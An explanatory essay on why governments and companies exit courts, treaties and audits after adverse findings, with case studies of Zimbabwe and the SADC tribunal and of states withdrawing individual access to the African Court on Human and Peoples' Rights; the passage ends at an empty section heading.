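# Why governments and companies leave courts, treaties and audits that find them at fault

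## What leaving an accountability mechanism means

An accountability mechanism is a court, tribunal, auditor or review body outside a government or company that can publicly find it at fault. Governments and companies mostly accept such bodies by choice, by signing treaties, joining industry codes and hiring auditors. Some leave after a finding against them. In March 2005 the United States left a protocol that let the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, hear complaints about how countries treat arrested foreigners. The court had by then heard three cases about foreigners on American death rows. In each case, American authorities had failed to give consulates the notice that a 1963 convention requires. The United States admitted the violations but disputed the remedy, which was for its courts to review death sentences that had become final.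 Leaving the protocol ended the court's power to hear further cases of this kind against the United States. According to Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005), a State Department official explained afterwards that the country would stay in the underlying convention and comply with the judgments already issued.

From here on, "exit" means ending all or part of a mechanism's power over oneself, so the partial American departure counts. The question is why some governments and companies exit after a loss when many others in the same position stay. This now matters in practice for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because several of them have published safety commitments and agreed to outside audits.

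### Exit and the other responses

An adverse finding is a ruling, order, award or audit report stating that a party broke its obligations. The party can comply by paying compensation, changing a law or correcting its accounts. It can ignore the finding and remain a member, which is non-compliance rather than exit. It can bargain with the other members to reform the mechanism. If it has enough control over the standard, it can rewrite it so that the same conduct no longer counts as a fault. It can also leave the mechanism.

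Helfer argues that leaving a treaty differs from breaking it in almost every practical respect, although researchers in international relations long treated both as "defection". A state can break a treaty in secret, but it has to announce an exit. Breach is unlawful and entitles the other members to retaliate under the treaty's own rules. They lose that entitlement if the state leaves under the treaty's terms, which is lawful, though they can still apply pressure by other means, such as trade sanctions. Unlike a state in breach, a state that has left can no longer send delegates to the treaty's conferences or nominate one of its nationals to the treaty's court.

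A government may leave publicly instead of quietly cheating, presumably in part because cheating is hard to hide once a court has described it in a judgment. Helfer adds that a public departure can placate groups at home and put pressure on the remaining members.

A government or company can also combine these responses. In the late 1990s, Trinidad and Tobago left a United Nations complaints procedure in order to rewrite the standard, then rejoined with a reservation, a statement that excluded complaints about the death penalty. The committee in charge of the procedure ruled the reservation invalid, and Trinidad and Tobago left again in 2000.

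### Forms of exit

Helfer's definition covers only a state that quits a treaty on its own and under the treaty's terms. Companies and groups of states have other routes to the same result, so the list here is longer:

- Denouncing a treaty. The state gives formal notice that it is leaving, and a treaty with many members normally stays in force among the rest.
- Revoking an optional declaration. Under some treaties a member accepts a court's power over certain cases by a separate statement, which it can take back without leaving the treaty. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction this way in the 1980s.
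- Abolishing the body. Member states jointly close a court or strip it of its powers. One unhappy government cannot do this alone, but if it persuades the others, nobody can use the court against any of them.
- Moving to another jurisdiction. A company changes its legal home and with it the courts and company law that govern disputes with its shareholders.
- Resigning from a code. A company gives up membership of an industry scheme, and with it the scheme's complaints procedure.
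- Replacing the auditor. The company still has an auditor, but not the one that criticised it. When the aim is a more favourable report, accountants call this opinion shopping.

Ways of leaving differ a good deal in how much oversight they remove. When a company changes auditors, for example, the new auditor may object to the same entry in the accounts.

### Notice periods and surviving obligations

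A state can rarely leave a treaty immediately. Most exit clauses require notice, usually of six or twelve months, but very few require the state to give reasons. Helfer's survey *Terminating Treaties* (2012) describes the typical notice as a letter of two or three paragraphs. During the notice period, the state still has all its obligations under the treaty and is answerable for any violations.

The notice period also gives a state time to reconsider and bargain. The United States once filed notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which governs airlines' liability to passengers, got the changes it wanted, and withdrew the notice before it took effect. But a short notice period can be dangerous. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only 90 days' notice, so a state could build nuclear facilities with the help that members receive, leave, and use them to make weapons.

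Some duties and claims also outlast the notice period. The general rule is in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets default rules for treaties between states. Leaving a treaty ends a state's future duties under it but does not affect rights or obligations that arose while the state was a member. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights applied this rule to Trinidad and Tobago in 2001, after the country had left the American Convention on Human Rights. The commission kept its power over everything the state had done before its exit took effect, including acts whose consequences appeared only later.

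Negotiators can extend this protection with a sunset clause, which keeps a treaty's obligations alive for a set time after exit. Investment treaties, under which foreign investors can often sue a government before private arbitrators, commonly protect existing investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years. The model treaty that the United States adopted in 2004 barred termination for the first ten years and protected existing investments for ten years after termination. Such clauses exist because an investor cannot easily move a mine or a power station. Without a sunset clause, a government could attract the investment, leave the treaty and seize the asset.

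### Treaties with no exit clause

If a treaty has no provision for leaving, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention lets a member leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The member must give at least twelve months' notice.

The wording on when states may leave a treaty is a vague compromise. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the text for the United Nations' International Law Commission, proposed to sort treaties by type. States could leave trade agreements, alliances and treaties of arbitration or judicial settlement, but not peace treaties or treaties that fix a boundary. This would have given states a fairly clear right to leave many international courts. The drafters could not agree on the list, and lawyers have argued ever since about which treaties imply a right to leave.

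North Korea's attempt to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997 illustrates the presumption. The covenant has no exit clause. The committee that monitors it replied that the omission was deliberate, since a protocol negotiated at the same time did provide for exit, and that the rights belonged to the country's people, not its government. The UN Secretary-General held, on different legal grounds, that North Korea needed the consent of every other member. Denmark, for one, refused. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report to the committee, apparently accepting that it was still a member.

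Nobody enforces the rule, though. The protocol that the United States left in 2005 had no exit clause either, and the United States gave no notice period. It is unsettled whether Article 56 bound the United States as customary law. Helfer also lists states that quit international organisations without the right to, including Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965. They came back within a few years, and the organisations agreed to treat the absence as a pause in participation. Helfer takes this as a sign that forbidding withdrawal may not be the best way to keep states cooperating.

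The Vienna Convention applies only to states. A company that wants to leave a code or dismiss an auditor has to look to its contract, the code's own rules and national law.

### Exit and voice

The standard terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. As he restated the point in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, people who are unhappy with an organisation can remain members or customers and complain in the hope of improving matters (voice), or they can take their business elsewhere (exit). In the original argument, exit was easy unless the person felt some loyalty, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money. A later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, revisited that comparison and discussed situations in which he thought he had underrated voice.

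Leaving a court or treaty is often harder than voice, which means pressing for change from within, because leaving can forfeit valuable benefits. But voice is difficult too. A government can lobby the other members about a court's powers or budget, but it cannot legitimately negotiate with the judges over a verdict.

A credible threat to leave can give a member's objections more weight. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, and returned to each after it had changed. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, models this effect. A weak member gains θ from joining an organisation, but the stronger members can later vote through a policy that reduces that gain to θ − x. If the weak member is free to leave and would get zero outside, it stays only if x is no larger than θ. Stronger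 members who want to keep it therefore avoid policies where x is larger than θ, and in the model it never has to threaten to leave. In the paper's data on organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where decisions did not need unanimity, which is where a weak member has most reason to want one.

Helfer's theory also treats an exit clause as insurance. Governments do not know how a treaty will turn out when they sign it, so they are more willing to join and to accept deeper commitments if they can leave. But a member can later use the clause to escape an obligation that has become inconvenient, and the other members, expecting this, invest less in the treaty. Negotiators try to make the conditions for exit strict enough to deter opportunistic withdrawals without discouraging other governments from joining.

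According to Helfer, how much an exit harms a state's reputation depends on how often the state leaves treaties and on whether other states see the exit as opportunism or as a response to changed circumstances. One such change, he says, is a tribunal interpreting a treaty in a way its drafters had not foreseen. This helps a government that has just lost a case, since it can describe almost any unwelcome judgment as unforeseen. In 2005, American officials described the consular rulings this way.

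### A rule for the decision

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. It is this text's own device and not a result from the literature. A party should leave if

a × L > B + R

Here L is the expected loss from future adverse findings, a is the share of that loss that leaving would remove (between 0 and 1), B is the value of the benefits given up by leaving, and R is the damage to reputation.

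In a hypothetical case, a government expects to lose $100 million (L) to investors' claims over the next decade. Leaving the treaty would avoid only 60% of that loss (a), because a sunset clause would keep some claims alive. The government would also lose membership benefits worth $30 million (B) and suffer $20 million in reputational damage (R). Leaving would save $60 million and cost $50 million, so the government leaves. If a longer sunset clause reduced the avoided loss to 40%, leaving would save $40 million and still cost $50 million, so the government would stay. The break-even value of a is (B + R) / L, which is 50% here.

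The rule leaves out the burden of a past finding, because leaving does not lawfully cancel it. A past loss matters because it can raise the party's estimate of L, since a party that has lost once may expect to lose again. L also depends on how easily a party can ignore findings and remain a member. Where nobody enforces findings, L is small and members have little reason to leave, so a weak mechanism may keep them all.

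The United States proposed the consular protocol in 1963 to protect Americans abroad. When it left, it gave up the right to sue under the protocol.

There is some evidence on how much leaving a treaty damages a state's reputation. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examines 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty. It compares how often the treaty's other members, and states outside it, ratified agreements with that state before and after the exit. Members ratified 7.9% fewer in the seven years after the exit, and outsiders showed no similar drop. The damage was therefore modest and mainly affected relations with the remaining members, which is narrower than a general loss of reputation.

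If a falls to 0.02, exit saves the government in the example $2 million and costs it $50 million. As a approaches zero, so does the left side, and avoiding future findings, however large, cannot justify leaving as long as B + R is positive. A party that leaves anyway has either misjudged a or has another motive. It may want bargaining power, object to the body on principle, or want to reach an audience at home. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* treats principled departures as a pattern distinct from pragmatic ones. Arias's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* argues that a withdrawal announcement works mainly as a cue to the leader's own supporters.

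### Why a list of leavers is not enough

To tell whether defeat drives parties out, we have to compare the parties that left with those that stayed. Most of the famous departures followed a defeat, but that could be true even if losing had no effect. Suppose a court has 200 member states and ten leave, nine of them after losing a case. If 171 of the 190 that stayed had also lost a case, then 9 of 180 losers left, or 5%, and so did 1 of the 20 states that had never lost, also 5%, so losing made no difference. If the same ten states left but only 19 of those that stayed had lost, then 9 of 28 losers left, about a third, compared with 1 of the 172 that had never lost.

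Threats complicate the count further. Helfer points out that treaty archives record exits but not threats to leave, or withdrawal notices that a state retracted before they took effect. A government that got its way by threatening to leave therefore looks the same in the archives as one that was satisfied with the treaty. For the same reason, Daßler and colleagues warn against concluding that an unused exit clause has no effect. But many recorded exits have nothing to do with a grievance, because states also leave treaties that are obsolete or that a newer agreement has replaced.

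Iran sued the United States on 16 July 2018 over renewed sanctions, relying on a 1955 friendship treaty, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court indicates provisional measures in order to preserve certain rights* (2018). On 3 October the court issued an interim order partly in Iran's favour, but had not yet ruled on whether the United States had broken the treaty. The United States announced later that day that it was ending the treaty, as DW reported in *US ends 1955 friendship treaty with Iran* (2018). The timing strongly suggests that the order played a part, although the lawsuit alone might have been enough to prompt the withdrawal.

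An exit usually takes effect some time after the party gives notice, so the effective date can mislead. Suppose a state gives notice in January, loses a case in June and ceases to be a member the following January. It decided to leave five months before the ruling, but the effective date makes the exit look like a response to it. The date of the notice is the better one to compare with the ruling. The date the case began also matters, because a party may give notice during a case that it expects to lose.

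## Zimbabwe and the closing of the Southern African tribunal

In November 2008, Zimbabwe lost a case before the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of fifteen states that promotes economic integration. The following August, Zimbabwe told the tribunal that it no longer accepted its authority. But SADC membership brought the tribunal's jurisdiction with it, so Zimbabwe could not lawfully leave the tribunal without leaving the bloc. Zimbabwe stayed in SADC, and within a few years the tribunal had stopped working for all fifteen members.

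### The tribunal and the land seizures

SADC's founding treaty of 1992 provided for a tribunal, but governments took until 2000 to agree on its rules, in a protocol (a supplementary treaty), and until 2005 to open it, in Windhoek, Namibia. A private person could sue a member state without its consent, after trying the national courts or if no national court could hear the case. Judgments were binding. If a state ignored one, the tribunal had to report this to the Summit, the meeting of heads of state, for "appropriate action".

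Much of the pressure for a court came from outside the region. Nathan's *The Disbanding of the SADC Tribunal* reports that foreign donors threatened in the late 1990s to cut their funding and called for a body that would hold members to their commitments. Donors were paying for about 80% of SADC's projects in 2004. The drafters of the tribunal's protocol, who included a British judge funded by the European Community, copied features of the European Court of Justice. Ariranga Pillay, the tribunal's last president, believed the region's leaders had set it up to get European money.

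At Zimbabwe's independence in 1980, a small number of white farmers held most of the best land. The government at first bought farms from willing sellers. In 2000 veterans of the independence war began invading white-owned farms, and the government backed them and started seizing farms itself. Amendment 17 to the constitution, passed in 2005, transferred listed farms to the state, allowed compensation only for improvements to the land, and barred the courts from hearing challenges to the seizures. Because farmers then had no national court to turn to, they could go straight to the tribunal in Windhoek.

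### What the tribunal held

Michael Campbell, a white farmer, sued Zimbabwe in the SADC Tribunal in October 2007. In December the tribunal ordered Zimbabwe to let him stay on his farm until it had decided the case. Another 77 people later joined his suit. In *Campbell v. Zimbabwe* (2008), the tribunal ruled against the government on every main point.

Zimbabwe argued that the SADC treaty only stated principles, and that nobody could sue over them until the members had adopted a protocol on human rights. The judges unanimously disagreed. Article 4(c) of the treaty requires members to act in accordance with "human rights, democracy and the rule of law", and the judges considered that enough for them to hear the case. Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016), in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, argue that the judges could reasonably have declined the case at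 this point.

The tribunal then held, again unanimously, that Amendment 17 had denied the farmers access to the courts. By four votes to one, it also found racial discrimination. The amendment did not mention race, but it affected only white farmers, which the majority called indirect discrimination. They added that they would have decided differently if the criteria had been reasonable, the owners had received fair compensation and the land had gone to poor and landless people. The dissenting judge thought that any redistribution would fall mainly on whites because they owned most of the farmland.

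Zimbabwe accepted that the farmers were entitled to compensation but said that Britain, the former colonial power, had agreed to pay it. The tribunal held that a state that expropriates land must pay for it. It ordered Zimbabwe to protect the farmers still on their land and to compensate three applicants it had already evicted.

Alter and colleagues think that a ruling on court access alone would have been a mostly symbolic victory for the farmers. The tribunal's findings on race and compensation threatened the whole land programme, President Robert Mugabe's signature policy.

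### Refusal, and the claim that Zimbabwe was never bound

Mugabe called the farmers' case "nonsense, absolute nonsense", and the invasions continued. In *Campbell v Zimbabwe* (2009), the SADC Tribunal granted the farmers' request for a declaration that the government was in contempt. The tribunal reported Zimbabwe's disobedience to the Summit three times, but the Summit never acted.

Zimbabwe therefore faced little penalty for ignoring the tribunal, but it still had reasons to go further. The farmers kept returning to the tribunal, and each new ruling put Zimbabwe back on the Summit's agenda. The protocol also obliged the other members to enforce the tribunal's judgments through their own courts. Zimbabwe's High Court refused to enforce them, as ESCR-Net's *Mike Campbell and Others v. Republic of Zimbabwe* reports, but South African judges agreed. Zimbabwe lost its appeal against enforcement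 in the Supreme Court of Appeal's *Government of the Republic of Zimbabwe v Fick* (2012), and it eventually paid $20,000 to stop the sale of property it owned in South Africa.

In 2009 Zimbabwe's justice minister, Patrick Chinamasa, took a 42-page memorandum to a meeting of his SADC counterparts. He argued that two thirds of the members had to ratify the tribunal's protocol, that too few had done so, and that Zimbabwe had not. He concluded that the tribunal had never legally existed and that its rulings were void.

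Chinamasa's legal argument was weak. Nathan points out that he was relying on an outdated text. In 2001 the members had made the protocol part of the SADC treaty and dropped the ratification requirement, and Mugabe had signed the change. Zimbabwe had also nominated one of the tribunal's judges and defended itself in the Campbell case without arguing that the tribunal lacked a legal basis. But the memorandum threw the ministers' meeting into disarray and delayed any discussion of sanctions.

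### How the tribunal closed

At the Summit of August 2010, the heads of state ordered an outside review of the tribunal. They took no action on five judges whose terms were about to expire, or on the seat of the Zimbabwean judge, whom Mugabe had withdrawn. That left four judges, too few to accept new cases. Reappointment needed the consent of every member, so Mugabe's refusal was enough to prevent it. His government told the press that the Summit had suspended the tribunal, but SADC's executive secretary denied this.

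The reviewer, Lorand Bartels of Cambridge University, concluded that the tribunal was lawful and could hear individuals' complaints. The region's justice ministers recommended reappointing the judges. In May 2011 the Summit instead halted all cases and declined to reappoint or replace any judges. In 2012 the ministers proposed a draft that still allowed private lawsuits, under narrower conditions, and left the existing judgments in force. According to the official communiqué of that August's Summit, the leaders wanted a tribunal that would hear only disputes between states. The minutes are secret, and several people told Alter and colleagues that Zimbabwe had worked with SADC staff to doctor the communiqué.

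By mid-2013 the contracts of the remaining judges and staff had run out. In August 2014 nine leaders signed a new protocol under which only states could bring cases, and any state could leave the tribunal with twelve months' notice. But the protocol needed the support of ten members, and by December 2018 no state had ratified it. It had therefore not legally ended individuals' access to the tribunal, but they still could not sue because there were no judges.

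### The South African rulings

South Africa's law society and a group of Zimbabwean farmers challenged President Jacob Zuma's role in the tribunal's closure. They won in the High Court in Pretoria and then in South Africa's Constitutional Court. In *Law Society of South Africa and Others v President of the Republic* (2018), the Constitutional Court unanimously found that both his support for the suspension and his signature on the 2014 protocol were "unconstitutional, unlawful and irrational".

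The majority relied largely on procedural grounds. Under the SADC treaty, three quarters of the members must agree to amend it or to dissolve one of its institutions. The leaders had in effect dissolved the tribunal by leaving its seats empty, and had then tried to make the change permanent through a protocol that needed the support of only ten members. The majority also held that a president may not sign away South Africans' existing right to bring cases. It said that the Summit had devised a "masterplan" at Zimbabwe's urging, and that Zimbabwe had found a "willing ally" in South Africa.

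Bates (2020), in *Law Society of South Africa and Others v. President of the Republic*, reports that South Africa withdrew its signature in 2019. A Tanzanian court cited the Pretoria judgment when it ordered the Tanzanian government to cooperate in appointing new judges. An arbitral tribunal had earlier found that Lesotho acted unlawfully by undermining the SADC tribunal, but judges in Singapore set that award aside. The SADC tribunal was still inactive in April 2020.

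### Two other courts under attack

Kenya and the Gambia also campaigned against regional courts after losing cases before them. Alter and colleagues compare these campaigns with Zimbabwe's, drawing on more than 50 interviews. All three courts were young and allowed individuals to sue governments.

In 2006 the members of the East African Community were Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. On 27 November its court blocked Kenya's nominees to the regional assembly, because Kenya had shared out the seats among its political parties instead of holding the election the treaty required. Kenya proposed abolishing the court, but the other two governments refused. Kenya then accused the court's two Kenyan judges of corruption, but failed to force them off the case. Finally, its attorney general drafted treaty amendments, which the three presidents endorsed on 14 December, 17 days after the ruling. The amendments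 created an appeals chamber, gave private parties only two months to file complaints against governments, and added grounds for removing judges. But Kenya still had to hold the election, which it did in May 2007, and the court went on to hear many human rights cases.

In June 2008 the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) held the Gambian government responsible for torturing a journalist and ordered it to pay him $100,000. While a second journalist's case was pending, the Gambia proposed requiring complainants to go through national courts first and limiting the court to treaties that the accused state had ratified. The Gambia had not ratified the UN convention against torture. Legal staff at the ECOWAS secretariat alerted judges, lawyers and rights groups. Eleven organisations protested publicly, lawyers filed an emergency suit, and a committee of legal experts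 from the member states advised against the changes. The justice ministers accepted the committee's advice in October 2009. The Gambia dropped its campaign but continued to ignore the court's judgments.

### Testing the explanation

All three communities take decisions by consensus, which should protect a court because a single friendly government can block a change to its powers. A hostile government therefore has to get around the normal procedure. Alter and colleagues argue that its success depends on whether the secretariat (the permanent staff who organise meetings and circulate documents) follows the rules on consulting outside groups, and on how well lawyers and human rights organisations can mobilise once they know of the plan.

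West Africa fits this account well, although the Gambia was also a small country with few allies. The paper's answer is that other governments had their own reasons to accept the Gambia's fairly mild proposals. For instance, many of the court's pending cases were against Nigeria, the region's dominant power. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Nigeria had led the campaign.

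In East Africa, the secretariat did not consult the regional law society, a well-funded body based in the same town as the court, and the amendments passed before the society could organise. This explains why the court was newly constrained, but not why it survived. Uganda and Tanzania rejected abolition in private talks, apparently before outside groups could have had much influence. They feared that the community itself might collapse, and Uganda's president hoped to lead it one day as a federation.

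Southern Africa is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Zimbabwe's campaign against the tribunal lasted almost four years, which gave the tribunal's supporters plenty of time to respond, and they won over the justice ministers. But they were weaker than their counterparts elsewhere. The regional lawyers' association was short of money, and Mugabe could dismiss the better-funded groups as Western fronts because their money came from abroad. The secretariat at first contradicted Zimbabwe's claims. It began withholding information from the tribunal's supporters only later, as Mugabe was starting to win, so the withholding may have been partly a result of his success.

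The rule on judges' terms probably mattered more than Alter and colleagues allow. SADC's protocol had no provision for a term that ended before governments had decided whether to renew or replace the judge, so the seat fell empty. An ECOWAS judge stays in office until a successor takes over, and that court kept hearing cases when governments delayed appointments for several years. Alter and colleagues doubt that a better rule would have saved a tribunal that had ruled for white landowners, and they may be right. But under the ECOWAS rule, Mugabe would have needed the other governments to act against the tribunal, whereas for much of the campaign he needed only to stop them from acting to preserve it.

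*Human Rights Litigation in Africa Under Attack* (Jamali and Faix, 2023) adds the continental human rights court to the comparison and gives more weight to court design, the size of the community, the power of the state and the subject of the ruling. With so many possible causes and only four courts, nobody can say with confidence which cause was decisive.

### Why the other governments went along

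Mugabe could paralyse the tribunal because he had a veto over appointments, but that does not explain why fourteen other governments let him do so with so few consequences for him.

Many of the other member states also had reason to fear the tribunal. In 2009 the monitoring group Freedom House rated only four of the fifteen members "free". A former official of the lawyers' association recalled Zimbabwe telling its neighbours, "if it happens to us, it happens to you next". Nathan adds that many of these states had won their independence recently and at great cost, and were unwilling to give up any of it to a regional body. Their ruling parties had fought colonial and white minority rule together, and Mugabe was a hero of that struggle. They also had little attachment to a court they had created partly to satisfy donors.

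If Zimbabwe had left SADC on its own, it would have lost all the benefits of membership, so B in the rule a × L > B + R would have been large. Closing the tribunal let it keep those benefits and prevented almost all future cases there, so a was close to 1. The other governments gave up a court they valued little and reduced their own risk of losing cases in it. The damage to reputation, R, was probably smaller too, because fifteen governments shared the blame and none had to announce an exit.

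Nathan and Alter and colleagues differ on how willing the other governments were to close the tribunal. Nathan thinks the closure reflected what SADC's governments valued most, their sovereignty and their solidarity with one another. Alter and colleagues stress the repeated compromises and think one of them could well have succeeded without Mugabe's obstinacy. The justice ministers' drafts support their view. But Mugabe fell from power in November 2017, and more than two years later the other governments had still not appointed the judges the tribunal needed to reopen.

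## Withdrawals from the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights

Since 2016, five governments have stopped their own citizens from suing them at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in Arusha, Tanzania, while remaining members of the court. This was much easier than what Zimbabwe did to avoid its tribunal. Zimbabwe could not lawfully withdraw on its own, so it had to disable the tribunal for fifteen countries.

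### The Article 34(6) declaration

In 1998, African governments agreed to create the court in a protocol to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty. The court's judgments are binding. A state that ratifies the protocol can be sued by other states and by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an older body whose decisions are not binding. Individuals and NGOs can sue the state only if it has made an optional declaration under Article 34(6), and an NGO also needs observer status with the commission.

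States that have not made the declaration allowing individual complaints rarely face cases at the court. *A crisis of design and judicial practice* (Adjolohoun, 2020) counts only three cases that the commission brought in ten years. Adjolohoun, who was the court's principal legal officer, adds that governments inserted the declaration at the last stage of drafting. Accepting individual complaints was also optional at first under the European Convention on Human Rights, but European governments later made it compulsory. Of the African Union's 55 members, 34 have ratified the protocol and 12 have at some time made the declaration, but none of the union's five largest contributors has ever made it.

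The protocol has no rule on revoking a declaration. In practice, a government does so by writing to the African Union. It remains bound by the charter and can still nominate judges. In *International courts and sovereignty politics*, Ravn, Plagis and Madsen call this arrangement "sovereignty by design" because governments built in the safeguard before the court had decided any cases.

### Rwanda and Tanzania

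Rwanda made its declaration in January 2013 and revoked it in a notice of 24 February 2016. Six cases against it were then pending, and at least three involved prominent opponents of the government. In one, the applicants were trying to stop a constitutional change that would let President Paul Kagame run for a third term. Another involved Stanley Safari, a politician whom Rwanda had convicted of taking part in the 1994 genocide. Victoire Ingabire, an opposition leader convicted of security offences and "genocide ideology", had brought the third, and the judges were about to hear oral argument in it.

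The government said it objected to the people suing, complaining that a fugitive from justice over the genocide had won the right to be heard and so gained "a platform for reinvention". It denied that Ingabire's case had anything to do with the decision. In January 2017 it stopped taking part in proceedings altogether, alleging that their outcome was fixed in advance. The court found some violations of Ingabire's rights that November, 21 months after Rwanda gave notice of withdrawal, so Rwanda had reacted to the lawsuit rather than to a defeat. Adjolohoun points out that nothing in the court's rules bars convicted people from suing, but he thinks the judges should have granted Rwanda the hearing it wanted on that question.

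By the time Tanzania, the court's host, withdrew in November 2019, it had been the defendant in 138 of the 255 cases the court had received. Most of the applicants were poor prisoners who said their trials had been unfair, and some had been sentenced to death. Lawyers and politicians had also sued over a ban on independent candidates and a rule against challenging presidential election results in the national courts.

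Tanzania said the court had applied its declaration "contrary to the reservations" attached to it. The reservations limited access to people who had first tried the Tanzanian courts, and required "adherence" to Tanzania's constitution. The first condition already applied to every case. Adjolohoun argues that the second would have defeated the purpose of the declaration, since applicants could not have challenged the constitution itself. Tanzania had also accepted a 2013 judgment against its constitution without invoking the reservation.

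Adjolohoun attributes Tanzania's withdrawal to "litigation fatigue". Tanzania had more than 60 orders to carry out and kept asking for more time to file its pleadings. The compensation was small and totalled about 154 million Tanzanian shillings, but the African Court had in effect reversed rulings of the country's highest court and awarded money to people that court had found guilty of crimes.

### Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia

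Benin's most persistent opponent at the court was Sébastien Ajavon, a businessman and opposition leader. A special court in Benin had sentenced him to 20 years in prison for drug trafficking, and he went into exile. In March 2019 the African Court found several violations, mainly of his right to appeal, and told Benin to annul the sentence. Benin did create an appeals chamber. In November 2019 the judges awarded Ajavon compensation that Adjolohoun puts at $66 million, a record for the court. Ravn and colleagues give a figure in CFA francs worth nearly three times as much.

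In the case of Ghaby Kodeih, the court ordered Benin on 28 February 2020 to halt the transfer of a businessman's property to a creditor who had won in the national courts. On 24 March Benin gave notice that it was withdrawing its declaration. It cited the order as an example of the court treating the declaration as "a licence to interfere with matters that escape its competence", and said the resulting legal uncertainty made the country less attractive economically.

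The court issued its most drastic order afterwards, on 17 April, when it told Benin, at Ajavon's request, to suspend the local elections due in a month. A minister replied that it would take a miracle for Benin to obey. On 30 April Benin's constitutional court held that the protocol governing the West African regional court was void because parliament had never approved its ratification. Zimbabwe had used a similar argument against the Southern African tribunal.

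Côte d'Ivoire had been on better terms with the court, and changed its law after losing a 2016 case about the make-up of its electoral commission. Then Guillaume Soro, a former prime minister who planned to run for president in October 2020, sued over a warrant for his arrest. On 22 April 2020 the African Court ordered the government to suspend the warrant and release 19 of his associates on bail. The government gave notice of withdrawal on 28 April, the same day an Ivorian court tried Soro in his absence and sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The government accused the African Court of "serious and intolerable acts" that undermined national sovereignty and the rule of law.

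Tunisia followed in 2025. Its government decided on 3 March to withdraw and notified the African Union on 7 March, according to the Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria. It gave no official reason (International IDEA, *Tunisia*, 2025). Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that in May 2023 the families of detained opposition figures had sued for their release. Tardzenyuy (2026), in *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power*, finds no single trigger but lists a series of rulings on the constitution, the detention of politicians and the independence of judges.

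### Which came first

Accounts of these exits often name a ruling that came after the notice.

| State | Exit notice | Case often linked to the exit | Date of ruling | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 24 February 2016 (received 3 March) | Ingabire: political prosecution | 24 November 2017 | Notice |
| Tanzania | 14 November 2019 (21 November in Adjolohoun) | Rajabu: mandatory death penalty | 28 November 2019 | Notice |
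| Benin | 24 March 2020 | Ajavon: compensation | 28 November 2019 | Ruling |
| Benin | 24 March 2020 | Kodeih: property seizure | 28 February 2020 | Ruling |
| Benin | 24 March 2020 | Ajavon: local elections | 17 April 2020 | Notice |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 28 April 2020 | Soro: arrest warrant | 22 April 2020 | Ruling |
| Tunisia | 7 March 2025 | Ghannouchi: detained politicians | 3 October 2024 | Ruling |
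| Tunisia | 7 March 2025 | Zorgati: judicial independence | 13 November 2024 | Ruling |

In the Rajabu case, the court ordered Tanzania to remove the mandatory death sentence for murder from its law. Ravn and colleagues report the view that the case was the final straw, but they also note that the judgment came days after Tanzania gave notice of its withdrawal. The judgment therefore cannot have prompted the withdrawal, though the pending case might have, because the court had been issuing interim orders on behalf of Rajabu and other prisoners facing execution since 2016.

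Ajavon's request to suspend the elections was also before the court when Benin gave notice, so the government may have expected an unfavourable ruling. Benin's justice minister publicly explained the withdrawal on 20 April, three days after the election order, so it is easy to connect the two. The timing leaves little doubt that Côte d'Ivoire was reacting to a ruling. For Rwanda and Tanzania, the dates fit a fear of future rulings better than anger at the judgments that people usually blame.

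### Notice, pending cases and the right to withdraw

In Ingabire's case, on 3 June 2016, the judges held that a declaration is a unilateral act of the state, outside the law of treaties, and that Rwanda was free to revoke it. But revocation would take effect only after twelve months and would not affect cases already filed. Tardzenyuy traces the notice period to an analogy with Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, the default rule for treaties with no exit clause, although the judges had held that treaty law did not govern the declaration. Adjolohoun complains that they barely explained why a declaration counts as a unilateral act, and that the court later issued an addendum to fill the gap. Rwanda objected that only the court's president had signed the addendum.

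The ruling affected many cases. Ajavon filed two more during Benin's notice year, and another frequent litigant, Houngue Eric Noudehouenou, filed four. The court had disposed of only 37 Tanzanian cases when Tanzania withdrew. Tardzenyuy cites figures that put the total at 124 by late 2024, so the court disposed of nearly 90 after the government announced its withdrawal. In June 2025, the judges applied the same rule to a pending case against Tunisia.

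Two Beninese jurists, Glory Hossou and Landry Adelakoun, sued in May 2020 to stop their country's withdrawal, arguing that it violated the right of access to justice under the African Charter. The African Court rejected the case on 2 December 2021 in *Hossou & Anor v Benin (admissibility)* (2021), which, despite its title, is a ruling on jurisdiction. The judges declared by ten votes to one that the court "lacks jurisdiction" (the operative part is reproduced in the African Court's *Dissenting Opinion*). The majority drew on the Rwanda ruling, according to the commentary *Hossou v. Benin (Judgment on Jurisdiction)* (2022). Because the court held that it had no power to decide whether revoking a declaration is compatible with human rights, a government is free to withdraw without any review by the court.

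### Remaining declarations and cases

Seven declarations remained at the end of 2025. The African Court Coalition's *Ratification & Declaration* listed eight in August 2024, and removing Tunisia's leaves those of Burkina Faso, The Gambia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi, Mali and Niger. The twelve declarations were never all in force at once, because Niger and Guinea-Bissau made theirs after the first four states had given notice of withdrawal.

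Adjolohoun estimates that the first four states to leave accounted for about 85% of the court's cases up to mid-2020. Tanzania alone had 143 of the 285 applications received by July 2020, and 108 of those were still pending. The court therefore kept a large backlog from countries whose citizens could no longer bring new cases after the one-year notice period.

### Leaders protecting their power

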